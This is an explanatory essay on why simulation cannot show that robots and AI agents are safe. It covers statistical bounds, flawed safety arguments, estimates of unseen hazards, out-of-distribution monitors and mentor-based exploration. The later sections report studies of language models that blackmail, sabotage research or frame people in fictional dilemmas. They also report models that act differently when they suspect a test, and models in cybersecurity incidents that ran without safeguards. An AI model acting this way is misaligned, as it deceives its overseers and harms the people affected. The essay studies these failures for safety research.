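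The ChatGPT study replays only one answer at a time, so it can't show consequences that take days to appear. It could show an agent deleting the mailing list without checking who uses it, but not the missed payments that follow. A reviewer would have to recognise the risk from the deletion alone. Simulating several turns of conversation didn't meaningfully improve the study's forecasts, but those forecasts concern faults that a grader can see in a single answer.

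Real conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities or access. If the old model couldn't manage mailing lists, few people would have asked it to, and the recorded conversations would contain almost no chances for the new model to delete the wrong list.

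## How much a clean record in simulation should reassure

Suppose the cleaning robot completes 10,000 simulated runs without an accident. It might be safe in the simulator, or it might have an accident once in 20,000 runs on average. If the runs are independent and each has a probability p of an accident, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the robot's record therefore rules out accident rates above about 3 in 10,000.

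Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3 percent.

The rule assumes that every run tests the same robot and that the runs are independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 situations repeated 100 times with trivial changes, the upper limit is closer to 3 in 100. If designers alter the robot after an accident, they have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different robot.

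Simulators can produce long records quickly. To show by testing that a robot has less than one accident in a billion hours, designers need 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 computers, each running the simulation at 100 times normal speed, this takes about four months. But the result applies only to the simulated world, because an accident that cannot happen there will never appear in the record, however often it would happen in a real house.

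### Allowing for a flawed simulator

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining a calculated risk with the chance that the calculation is wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

The chance of catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the chance that the argument for safety is sound, times the chance of catastrophe if it is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, times the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. For a simulator, a sound argument can mean that the simulator includes every hazard that matters.

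Suppose a robot has one catastrophic accident per billion hours in simulation, and there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator lacks a relevant hazard. If it does, the real robot has such an accident once per 100,000 hours. The risk from missing hazards is then 0.01 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million per hour, which makes the total risk roughly 100 times the simulated figure.

The table shows what more simulation would achieve if the robot's actual accident rate in the simulator equaled the limit from the rule of three.

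| Simulated hours without an accident | Accidents per billion hours, simulator only | Accidents per billion hours, allowing for missing hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 30 million | 100 | 199 |
| 300 million | 10 | 110 |
| 3 billion | 1 | 101 |
| 3 trillion | 0.001 | 100 |

The early hours of simulation are well worth running because they cut the total from 1,090 to 199. After about 30 million hours, most of the remaining risk comes from hazards the simulator may lack, and more simulation doesn't reduce that part.

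A clean record can still remove most of a designer's worries. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 9 percent chance that the robot has a dangerous flaw the simulator can show, a 1 percent chance that it has one the simulator can't show, and a 90 percent chance that it has neither. A long enough clean record rules out the first possibility, so the chance of a dangerous flaw falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. The chance of a flaw the simulator can't show rises slightly, from 1 to 1.1 percent, because ruling out one possibility makes the remaining ones more likely.

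### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues asked how far to trust a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed, the probability rises to just over one in a million.

"Probing the Improbable" uses several kinds of record to estimate how often serious flaws occur. A statistical model of biomedical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though the staff have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right. Neither figure measures errors in simulators, but both make a 1 in a billion chance of error look far too optimistic.

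The paper divides flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. In the simulated house, a mistake in the accepted physics of electricity would be a flaw of theory, and leaving the outlets off the walls would be a flaw of model. A flaw of calculation would be a programming error, like the one that recorded enormous forces on landing aircraft as zero. Testing the physics more thoroughly reduces only the chance of a flaw of theory.

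A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for RHIC, an American particle collider, relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for a very long time without destroying the Moon or the stars. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the calculation and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

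Ord and colleagues appear to be mistaken about Castle Bravo, which they present as a dramatic case of a flawed model. They blame the neglected lithium-7, the explanation that Bates and Chadwick reject. This doesn't affect their formula, and they also allow for a more serious error. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their whole approach is wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand, the other 10 percent raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

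If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can be far higher but only very slightly lower. For moderate risks, a flaw may be as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who discussed collider disasters with probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the calculation is so much larger that it makes no practical difference whether the result is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

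Defenders of simulation can also object that the formula makes every safety argument hopeless, since nobody can prove that an argument has no flaws. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the chance of relying on a flawed one. If two teams build separate simulators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of missing a particular hazard, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000. But engineers who trained on the same textbooks will tend to overlook the same things. If the second team misses half of what the first team misses, the chance that both miss the hazard is 1 in 200, which is only half the chance with one simulator.

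The formula matters much less for ordinary risks. If a robot drops one simulated plate in every hundred, adding 1 in 10 million to that rate makes almost no difference. The formula becomes important when someone uses a simulator to claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

### Estimating what is missing

The 1 percent chance of a missing hazard in the example was invented, and it may be too low. In the LAAS study of the weeding robot, the simulator could not show two of the five problems that appeared in the field. For a household robot, it is reasonable to assume that the simulator lacks something relevant. The risk then depends on how often the missing hazards cause harm. If a hazard is certainly missing but causes a catastrophe only once in 10 million hours, the result is the same as in the example.

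Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, without a list of the kinds that could occur. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is s/n, where s is the number of kinds of surprise that have occurred exactly once and n is the total number of observations.

The method works because a kind that has occurred once could easily not have occurred at all. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n observations is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of s/n:

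Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

After n observations, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is, on average, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, where pᵢ is the probability of kind i. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the fraction of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once, and its average is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate is therefore slightly too large on average, but the two sums are almost equal when each kind is rare.

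After 100 million test miles, a company facing Koopman's list of 100 kinds of surprise would have met about 100 surprises, with about 37 kinds occurring exactly once. The method therefore estimates a 37 percent chance (37/100) that the next surprise will be new. With Koopman's other list, of 100,000 kinds, practically all of the 100 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, so the estimate would be close to 100 percent. Both estimates match the true share of risk left after fixing every surprise met so far, although the method uses only the company's own log.

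In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the method to deciding when to release software. Their upper bound, s/n, holds only on average. In their simulated test with 20 equally common defects and 50 observations, s/n averaged 8.1 percent and the true probability averaged 7.7 percent. But s/n was at least as high as the true probability in only 57 percent of samples, so a developer who relied on one sample could easily have underestimated the risk.

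The method also needs a record of every encounter with a bug. Bug archives like ArduPilot's usually have one entry per bug, however many people ran into it, so every bug would appear to have been seen only once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their approach only on invented populations because real archives rarely contain the data it needs.

The observations also have to come from the real world. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same estimate to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of behaviour, and it worked reasonably well on six real programs. But it covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. If designers apply it to simulated houses, they will learn when the simulator has no new behaviour left to produce, which helps them decide when to stop, but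 they will learn nothing about real houses.

Even with perfect data from real houses, an estimate of how often new kinds of surprise occur doesn't distinguish a scratched table from a fire. If a fleet met a new kind of surprise once in a million hours, the designers still wouldn't know whether the next one would kill somebody. They also can't wait for each kind of catastrophe to happen once so that they can count them.

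Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model indirectly by comparing its predictions about smaller, more common accidents with the real record. If a simulator predicts 100 minor collisions a year and the real fleet has 300, designers have a reason to distrust its predictions about major ones. If the numbers agree, the simulator is probably right about whatever minor and major collisions have in common, but it could still be missing a hazard that causes only major ones.

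### The distance needed on real roads

Testing in the real world avoids the problem of missing hazards but takes much longer. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Based on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

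This is the minimum distance, because it assumes a perfect record. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone and need other methods too. Simulation is an obvious candidate.

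Driverless fleets have since grown much larger than the 55 cars Google was testing. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is stronger evidence than the record at 127 million miles because it covers more distance and shows a larger reduction, 95 percent instead of 90.

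Waymo's record of 271 million miles doesn't meet Kalra and Paddock's standard, although the distances are nearly equal. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures don't establish that those miles were free of deaths. Its software has also changed many times, while the formula assumes one unchanging driver. Real miles include only the hazards of the places where the cars drove. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so even a flawless record there would be weak evidence of how the software would handle a blizzard.

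### A probability for what nobody has thought of

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can sensibly give a probability to dangers nobody has conceived of. The difficulty is that the probabilities of all possible explanations must add up to 1, so an engineer who divides the whole amount among falls, collisions and electrical faults has none left for anything else.

Abner Shimony, in *Scientific Inference* (1970), proposed reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something not on the list. This lets an engineer allow for unforeseen dangers, but it is hard to see how evidence should change the amount reserved. Suppose a robot works for 10,000 real hours without an accident. The chance of that record is about 1 in 22,000 if the unknown danger strikes once in 1,000 hours, and 99 percent if it strikes once in a million. The catch-all doesn't specify a rate, so the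 engineer can't work out how much the record counts against it.

Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), considered this problem intractable because solving it would require predicting the future of science. He recommended comparing the named theories only with one another, which removes the catch-all from the calculation. His advice is sensible for choosing between two theories of gravity, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to release a robot, because that decision depends on the total risk.

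Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives historical reasons to take the catch-all seriously. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the accepted ones did and that later scientists adopted. For example, Darwin, Galton and Weismann each developed a theory of heredity without conceiving of important alternatives. But Stanford's cases concern fundamental theories about things nobody could observe directly, while designers of a simulated kitchen mostly need well-tested physics. The disasters at Bikini and in the 737 MAX also involved no new science. The historical record may therefore exaggerate the danger for these designers.

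Economists have studied how probabilities should change when someone thinks of a new possibility. In "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013), Karni and Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their proportions. Suppose an engineer expects 60 percent of a robot's accidents to be falls and 40 percent to be collisions, then learns about electrical faults and gives them 20 percent. By this rule, falls drop to 48 percent and collisions to 32 percent, which preserves the ratio of three to two. The rule doesn't determine what probability the electrical faults should get. In "Awareness of Unawareness" (2017), Karni and Vierø extended the theory to people who expect to encounter consequences they can't yet describe. The probability such a person gives to the unknown can be inferred from their choices, but the theory doesn't establish whether that probability is reasonable.

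Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that the proportions should always stay the same. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter a close friend's house when the partner was supposed to be working, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they are planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the party would explain the secrecy that had counted against friendship. A newly discovered hazard could likewise change what an engineer takes an old accident to be evidence for. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson still treat unknown possibilities as something people can reason about.

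Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive Reasoning about Unawareness*, suggest that someone whose plans have often met with surprises can infer that more are coming, even without being able to describe any. The Good-Turing estimate is a precise version of this inference, and both are reliable only if the future resembles the past.

Critics of such numbers are right that the numbers can be arbitrary. An engineer who wants to release the robot can make the problem seem to disappear by putting the chance of a missing hazard at one in a million instead of 1 percent. But leaving the number out has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is less defensible than any rough guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people often have to act on imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example,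 had no large set of trials to rely on.

It often helps to ask how likely a missing hazard would have to be to change the decision. If society will tolerate one accident in a million hours, and a missing hazard would cause one in 100,000 hours, the robot is acceptable only if the chance that the simulator lacks such a hazard is below 10 percent. Engineers may be able to agree on whether the chance is below 10 percent, even if they can't agree on a figure. If the limit is one accident in a billion hours, the chance has to be below 1 in 10,000, and hardly any simulator of a real house could justify that much confidence.

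### Alarms for unfamiliar situations

Designers can also prepare for hazards missing from the simulator by having the robot detect conditions that differ from those in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes changes in what the robot perceives, such as nightfall, from changes in how the world responds, such as tyres losing their grip. When the detector raises an alarm, the robot can ask for help, stop or hand over to a simpler controller.

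This is harder for an agent than for a program that sorts photographs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent's own actions affect what it perceives next, so a monitor has to judge whole sequences of events rather than separate images.

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, studied changes that leave each measurement looking normal. If the tube of an insulin pump is partly blocked, for example, the doses and blood-sugar readings may stay within their usual ranges even though a given dose now lowers blood sugar less than it should. Banerjee and Gupta use "unknown unknown" only for changes of this kind that were absent from development and testing, so their term is much narrower than "a danger nobody has thought of."

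They built eight tests with such changes and found that existing detectors, which look for unusual data, did far worse on them. They also found that many good scores in earlier research depended on unrealistic help. Some researchers had set the alarm's threshold using the test data, or used the correct answers to count missed detections as successes. With this help, even methods that had learned nothing could match the leading detectors.

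The researchers' own detector repeatedly works out simple equations relating the machine's signals and checks whether they still match the equations for normal operation. It beat the existing detectors on all eight tests and on six other sets of real data, without the unrealistic help. This is good evidence that a monitor can detect some problems it has never seen. But the researchers chose the problems to fit their own definition, so the tests don't show how well the detector would handle a danger its designers had not foreseen.

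An alarm reduces the harm that missing hazards cause, which more simulation can't do. In the earlier example, a monitor that prevented half of the accidents from missing hazards would cut the total risk from about 1 in 10 million hours to about 1 in 20 million. But the alarm has to sound in time. A blocked tube gives some warning, while a wet mop in an outlet may give none before the short circuit. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a monitor could improve by comparing the probability of each change with that of its reverse, and found no additional advantage.

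The same paper warns that operators who get many false alarms can learn to ignore real ones. Suppose a danger arises once in 100,000 hours, and a monitor that checks every hour detects 95 percent of dangers but gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of safe hours. Operators would get about 100 false alarms for every real one. If the robot stops automatically at each alarm, nobody has to stay alert, but stopping has to be safe. During the San Francisco power cut, stopping was part of the problem for Waymo's cars.

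## Whether caution learned in simulation carries over to new dangers

A simulator without electrical outlets could still make a robot safer around them if practice with other dangers made it careful in general. The 2016 proposal for simulated exploration relies partly on this possibility. It suggests that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then behave more conservatively in the real world. For example, a robot that has flooded bathrooms and melted buckets on stoves in simulation might learn to slow down near anything it doesn't recognise.

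The same proposal warns that simulated catastrophes may be idiosyncratic, and that agents can then overfit to them. The robot would avoid baths and stoves but still mop electrical outlets. The proposal suggests practice environments with many conceptually different pitfalls that share enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict the next one. Most experiments have tested an easier case, in which the danger stays the same and its surroundings change.

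### Known dangers in new surroundings

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, put agents in grids of 25 squares, with one lava square and one goal square. Agents could handle their training grids perfectly, but a standard agent trained on 1,000 grids still walked into lava in new ones.

Training nine networks separately and averaging their estimates of how good each action was made these deaths much rarer. So did adding a blocker, an extra network that learned from past accidents to block actions that led straight into lava. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

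Averaging several agents did not significantly reduce deaths in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. The fatal move in the grids comes one step before the lava, but a bad jump in CoinRun is fatal several steps before landing, because the agent can't change course in mid-air. Disagreement among the agents helped predict deaths, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask for help. But it helped most when death was one step away, which is too late to save an agent that has already jumped.

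These networks were small by current standards, and newer agents may do better. However, the test was much easier than the one that matters for simulated exploration, because the only danger was lava, which the agents had already encountered.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes CARL, an agent meant to behave like an experienced driver in a rental car, who drives slowly until the car feels familiar. CARL practises in environments that differ in some hidden property and learns several models of how the world responds. In a new environment, it uses these models to predict a range of outcomes for each plan. One version of CARL judges a plan by the average of the worse half of its predicted outcomes. If a plan's four predicted outcomes are worth 10, 10, 4 and −8, the overall average is 4, but the worse two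 average −2, so this version would prefer a plan that always earns 3.

The tests included driving a wider car and balancing poles up to three times as long as any in training. CARL earned more reward and had fewer failures than competing methods. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to be careful when it is unsure what its actions will do.

But the catastrophes were of familiar kinds, such as a falling pole. A second version of CARL, which penalizes the predicted chance of catastrophe, needs designers to label the catastrophic states during practice, so it would learn nothing from any harm they left unlabeled. CARL's caution also depends on its models predicting a bad outcome. If none of the practice environments includes electricity, the models may all predict that a wet outlet is harmless.

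### Language models in fictional dilemmas

A language model starts with an advantage over these agents, because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing about danger and wrongdoing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested what a model needs to apply such knowledge in new situations. They put versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

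| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

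The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved results there but did not reduce misbehaviour in this kind of audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is the overfitting that the 2016 proposal warned about.

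The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of the dilemmas instead of about 1 percent.

The advice resembles the tests in that both involve someone who could reach a goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were written to target blackmail. In a separate experiment, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. So general lessons can carry over to a danger that the training didn't target, but in this case they didn't eliminate it.

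Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different values from identical examples if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. This is another reason to teach principles as well as examples.

A remedy for a known fault can work beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults in larger models, in longer audits and on a benchmark the agents had not used. But people had already identified all ten faults and learned to measure them.

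*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, gives a less hopeful view from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. The team thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training worked only narrowly.

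These experiments mostly concern behaviour that a model can recognise as wrong, such as blackmail. But an office agent may delete a mailing list without having learned that the payroll program uses it. Good values will prevent that accident only if they lead the agent to check what depends on the list before deleting it. To test this caution, researchers would have to hide the harmful consequence from the model and see whether it looks for one.

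### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, so its test record may not show how careful it will be elsewhere. The December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. The model often recognised that Anthropic was testing it, and it misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal representations of that suspicion.

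Believing that nothing is real can make a model look safer in a test than it is, but it can also make the model more dangerous if the belief is wrong. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, for example, the models may have tended to assume that real systems were simulated.

Researchers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have become suspicious from having read about them.

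### Why an agent can't safely learn every danger by exploring

If practice doesn't prepare an agent for a new danger, the agent could try to learn about it by exploring the world. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment a computer could describe. For these agents, such exploration ends in destruction or incapacitation.

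Suppose the cleaning robot has put a wet mop in an outlet five times, survived, and decided never to do it again. A computer could model a world that matches the real one so far, but in which a sixth attempt brings perfect reward forever. An agent with the guarantee can't ignore that world, so it has to try a sixth time, and the same argument applies to a seventh. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that chance is at most about 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

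The theorem assumes a world where near-perfect reward never lasts forever, but Cohen and colleagues note that the result holds for all existing agents of this kind even without that assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the best behaviour only on average over time.

The guarantee is too dangerous to meet, even though it is lenient in one way. It requires only that the agent do as well as anyone could from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal because it can do nothing better there.

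An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two actions. The first always gives half a point. The second either never gives anything or starts giving one point per step at some unknown time. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the second action already gives points, so trying it once is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give points falls to about 1 percent. The agent then expects to lose more than it gains by trying again, so it stops exploring. It will therefore miss the extra points even if the second action starts giving them at step 200.

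This agent stops because of the probabilities it started with, and those can't come from accidents it hasn't had. Caution about any danger an agent has never met also has to come from elsewhere, whether from its designers, from human writing, or from someone showing it what to do.

### Asking a mentor

An agent with a mentor doesn't have to try an unknown action to find out whether it is disastrous. But it can't ask about everything, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to other situations. Plaut and colleagues describe when this is safe with an assumption called local generalisation:

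|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is how different two situations are. L is a constant that limits how quickly the risk of following the mentor's advice from one situation in another grows as the two become more different. If L is 0.01 and the two situations are 0.1 apart, doing in one what the mentor would do in the other adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk of catastrophe.

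Small risks add up over many steps, so Plaut and colleagues aim to bring the agent's total risk close to the mentor's, rather than just its average risk per step.

The assumption also depends on how the agent describes its situation. If the robot's description of a wall leaves out the outlets, a bare wall and a wall with an outlet are at distance zero, even though they can require different actions. The robot would then apply advice about the first to the second, with no sign that it should ask again.

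Learning from a mentor can also take a very long time. In the later result of Plaut and colleagues, which covers reward as well as safety, the upper limit on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Reducing the limit per step tenfold takes 10^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many with one dimension and 10 billion times as many with four. This is a worst-case limit, and a real agent may learn much faster, but describing a situation in a real house takes far more than four dimensions.

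Practice in a simulator that omits a danger could make a robot less cautious about that danger in the real world. The agents that Plaut and colleagues study begin with no knowledge, so everything is unfamiliar at first. But a robot that has wet thousands of simulated outlets without harm would find a real outlet familiar and see no reason to ask for help. The same could happen with the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, which tends to consult its mentor when it expects to learn a lot. If it has learned in a simulator that outlets are harmless, it will expect to learn little by asking about them. Designers can reduce this problem by having the robot treat everything as unfamiliar until it has encountered it in the real world, but they will then need many more hours of a mentor's time.

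### Real exposure in reversible steps

Designers can also introduce an agent to the world gradually, starting where mistakes do little harm. The 2016 proposal gives the example of a quadcopter that experiments freely while far from the ground, because a person or a safer program would have time to rescue it. The cleaning robot could start in a real test house with a breaker that cuts the power quickly, where it would damage no more than a mop while learning that a wet outlet is dangerous.

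*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to recognise states it can't leave by itself, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agent tries to avoid these states and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it learned faster than existing methods and needed less help. Asking for help works when a person can put the object back, but it may come too late once a fire has started.

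The agent has to know which steps are reversible before it takes them. Plaut and colleagues mention a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that infers this from the order of events. If a whole vase always comes before a broken one, the agent can conclude that broken vases don't become whole again. But the method needs examples to learn from, and it is safer to use recordings of people's accidents than to let the agent have its own.

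A gradual release also limits how many accidents a newly discovered danger causes. Suppose a hazard missing from the simulator causes one accident in 100,000 hours of operation, and engineers need 30 days after the first accident to find the cause and stop the robots. A fleet of 1,000 robots working day and night would have about seven more accidents in that time, while a fleet of ten would have about a 7 percent chance of having another. The first accident still happens in both cases, so a small release isn't enough when the accident must never happen.

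Some dangers also appear only at full scale, as when robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets during a power cut. A company that expanded from ten cars to hundreds between power cuts would learn nothing about this danger while its fleet was small.

### Whether good simulations weaken other precautions

Mentors and test houses are expensive, so a company with an excellent simulated record may be tempted to use them less. The evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. Boeing still assumed after its simulator tests that pilots would respond correctly, but the maker of the weeding robot distrusted its simulator and hardly used it.

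The models in the recent cybersecurity incidents ran without their usual safeguards, but belief that the environment was sealed can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also ran without them in the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately included internet access. The purpose in both cases was to evaluate what the model could do.

The harm from dropping a precaution depends on which accidents it was preventing. In the robot fleet example, a simulator reduced accidents from 1,000 a year to 145, 50 of which had causes it didn't model. Suppose human overseers would prevent 80 percent of accidents of every kind.

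| Precautions | Accidents with modelled causes | Accidents with unmodelled causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Overseers only | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Simulator only | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Both | 19 | 10 | 29 |

If a company replaces its overseers with a simulator, its total accidents will fall from 200 to 145, but those with unmodelled causes will rise from 10 to 50. The replacement increases the total harm if each accident with an unmodelled cause does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as one with a modelled cause. The company may still conclude that it made the right choice because it has fewer accidents.
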